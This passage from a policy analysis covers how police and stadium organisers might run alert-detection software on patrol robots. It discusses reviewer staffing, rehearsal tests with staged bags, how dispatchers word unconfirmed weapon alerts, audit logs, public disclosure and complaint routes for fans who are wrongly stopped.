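The factor of 0.7 keeps each reviewer below the 70% workload above which operators tend to perform worse. Suppose the busiest 15 minutes bring 30 alerts, a rate of 120 an hour, and each takes 45 seconds to check. That requires about 2.1 reviewers, so the match needs three. At 56 alerts an hour, one would be enough. Turning off alerts for the type of event that causes the most false ones may therefore be cheaper than hiring two more people.

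Because early tests had produced few alerts, SNCF similarly decided that its existing staff could handle them. The principle works only if the rehearsal resembles the real event, so a test in a half-empty stadium on a dry afternoon is a poor guide to the number of alerts at a sold-out match on a wet night.

The rehearsal should also measure how many bags the software misses. Staff could leave 20 bags around the stadium, in places the robots pass, and record which ones the software flags. If it flagged 18, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, but with so few bags the true figure could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. Even if it flagged all 20, it might be missing as many as one bag in seven. The police would have to repeat the test over several matches before relying on the result.

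Tests with weapons are harder to stage safely. At Willesden Green, police showed weapons to the cameras while the station was closed, though mainly to train the software to recognise them. A stadium could run a similar test on an empty concourse after warning the dispatcher, but it would not show how well the software detects a gun in a crowd.

### Stewards at once, armed officers after a check

How much checking an alert needs depends on the harm a wrong response could do:

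| Alert | First response | When the supervisor calls the police |
|---|---|---|
| Overcrowding or a blocked exit | Nearest steward goes at once | If the stewards need help |
| Person on the ground | Steward with first-aid training goes at once | If the steward reports a crime |
| Unattended bag | Steward looks for the owner without touching the bag | If nobody claims it |
| Possible weapon | Two reviewers check the live video together | If they confirm it or cannot rule it out within a minute |

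The software could send the first three alerts straight to a steward's phone, with a human only on the loop. A reviewer would look at the picture while the steward was walking and cancel the alert if it was wrong. A false alert about crowding takes up a few minutes of a steward's time, but people could die if a real one comes late. The police would still have to limit the number of false alerts, because with too many, stewards would start to ignore their phones or be drawn away from busy gates.

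A human must approve any alert about a possible weapon before anyone acts on it, because a mistake could put an innocent fan at gunpoint. Requiring two reviewers to approve makes such a mistake less likely, but it also makes them more likely to dismiss a real gun. Suppose the reviewers judge independently, and each approves 10% of false alerts and dismisses 10% of real ones. If both must approve, only 1% of false alerts get through, but only 81% of real ones do. If one approval is enough, 99% of real alerts get through, along with 19% of false ones.

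Neither rule is good enough alone, so when the reviewers disagree, the supervisor should have a minute to get another camera angle. If the doubt remains, the police should hear about both the object and the disagreement. Because a bad picture can mislead both reviewers, their judgments would not be fully independent, and a second angle may help more than a second reviewer.

### What to tell the officers

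Stating the doubt is necessary but probably not enough. For *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, the criminologist Paul Taylor put 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator and randomly varied what the dispatcher told them. Some then faced a man who pulled a phone from his pocket. Of the officers who had heard that he might have a gun, 62% shot him, according to Inlander's *Study*, compared with 6% of those who had heard that he appeared to be holding a phone.

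Most of the first group shot despite the word "might", so the fan could still have been in danger if the dispatcher at gate 4 had kept the reviewer's "may". A better message would give the officers a specific harmless explanation, for example: "Camera software flagged a long object. One reviewer thinks it is a flagpole. Nobody at the gate has reported a gun." Nobody has tested this wording, and officers who expect a flagpole may react too slowly to a real gun.

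The urgency of a call also affects what officers expect. Gillooly (2019) argues that a high-priority dispatch brings more cars at higher speed and prepares officers psychologically for danger. Her example is the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr., whom police arrested in 2009 after his attempt to unjam his own front door was reported as a possible break-in. The supervisor and dispatcher should therefore set the priority by what someone has confirmed, not by the worst thing the alert could mean.

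When a reviewer cancels an alert, the word "cancelled" should cover the picture on every recipient's screen, even if they have zoomed in. The image itself should carry the label "unconfirmed" so that a screenshot keeps the warning. Once officers are on their way, they can too easily miss a message on a screen, so the dispatcher should cancel by radio and wait for each unit to acknowledge.

### Records and complaints

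The log should start with the software's output and add the name of each person who saw the alert, what they decided and when. It should also record changes to the settings and who approved them. Individual logins, which officers had in Cannes, make it possible to keep this log without handwritten entries. If an alert leads to a stop, the police record of the stop must mention the alert, and the force must keep the original video from before the alert.

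Keeping video of everyone the software wrongly flagged would create its own privacy problem. The force could have somebody recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts soon after the match, then delete any video not needed for a complaint or investigation.

For each deployment, the Policing Project wants police to disclose at least how they used the robot, the nature of the incident, the data and analytics involved, and the outcome. That would reveal the stop at gate 4 but not the hundreds of alerts that reviewers dismissed. The force should also disclose the number of alerts of each type, how many were correct, how many were useful, and how many staged events the software missed.

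Police publish more when the law requires it. After New York amended its disclosure law in 2025, the NYPD wrote *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a separate policy for small robots called Throwbots. But a stadium's neighbours also need to know how well the robots worked. The Comité d'évaluation suggests considering yearly public meetings for this.

Officers should give anyone they stop because of an alert a slip with the alert's number and the name of the force that operates the robot, since a fan can hardly complain about an alert he doesn't know about. An investigator from outside that force could then use the number to find the alert in the log. The Policing Project proposes either a right to sue or an independent body with the power to provide redress. The independent body would probably be more useful to a fan with bruised wrists who missed the match, since a lawsuit could cost him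 far more than he would win.

### Delay, cost and reviewers who approve everything

Stationing officers near the gates in advance is safer than sending them towards a person while the reviewers are still deciding, because it shortens the response without telling them whom to suspect. In the Met's face recognition trial, officers who set off early tried to stop people whom the reviewers then rejected as matches. A minute's check could still lead to deaths in a real attack. Accepting that risk avoids sending armed officers after every flagpole that triggers an alert, and witnesses would probably be calling for help by then anyway.

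The staffing is harder to defend. The plan needs four drivers, three reviewers and a supervisor. If detection ran from three hours before a two-hour match until two hours after it, as the Paris police arranged during the Olympics, these eight people would work 56 hours in total, not counting breaks. Limited battery life could also keep some of the robots off patrol for part of that time. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) lists it among the weaknesses of current machines.

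Letting the robots drive themselves would help only a little. In *I call shotgun!*, more than 100 novices used a robot for a search task and did best when it drove and they concentrated on searching. But someone would still have to walk beside each robot in a crowd.

The organiser should therefore compare the robots with the simplest alternative, eight extra stewards at a similar match. If the stewards find more of the staged bags and blocked exits, the organiser should spend the money on them instead. The police could still keep one robot for inspecting suspicious packages, a task that needs no detection software.

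The last objection is that reviewers may approve everything, which would make the other safeguards look better than they are. The police can test for this by mixing 20 known false alerts into the rehearsal. A reviewer who approves most of them is not providing a check. The supervisor should repeat the test during the season.

Reviewers may also approve alerts because doing so is safer for them. If a reviewer expects punishment for dismissing one real gun but none for approving alerts for 50 flagpoles, she will approve the flagpole alerts. The Défenseure des droits has asked how much freedom staff really have once an alert reaches them. A commander can give them more freedom by promising in writing, before the match, that no reviewer will face discipline for honestly but wrongly dismissing an alert, and by accepting responsibility for those mistakes.
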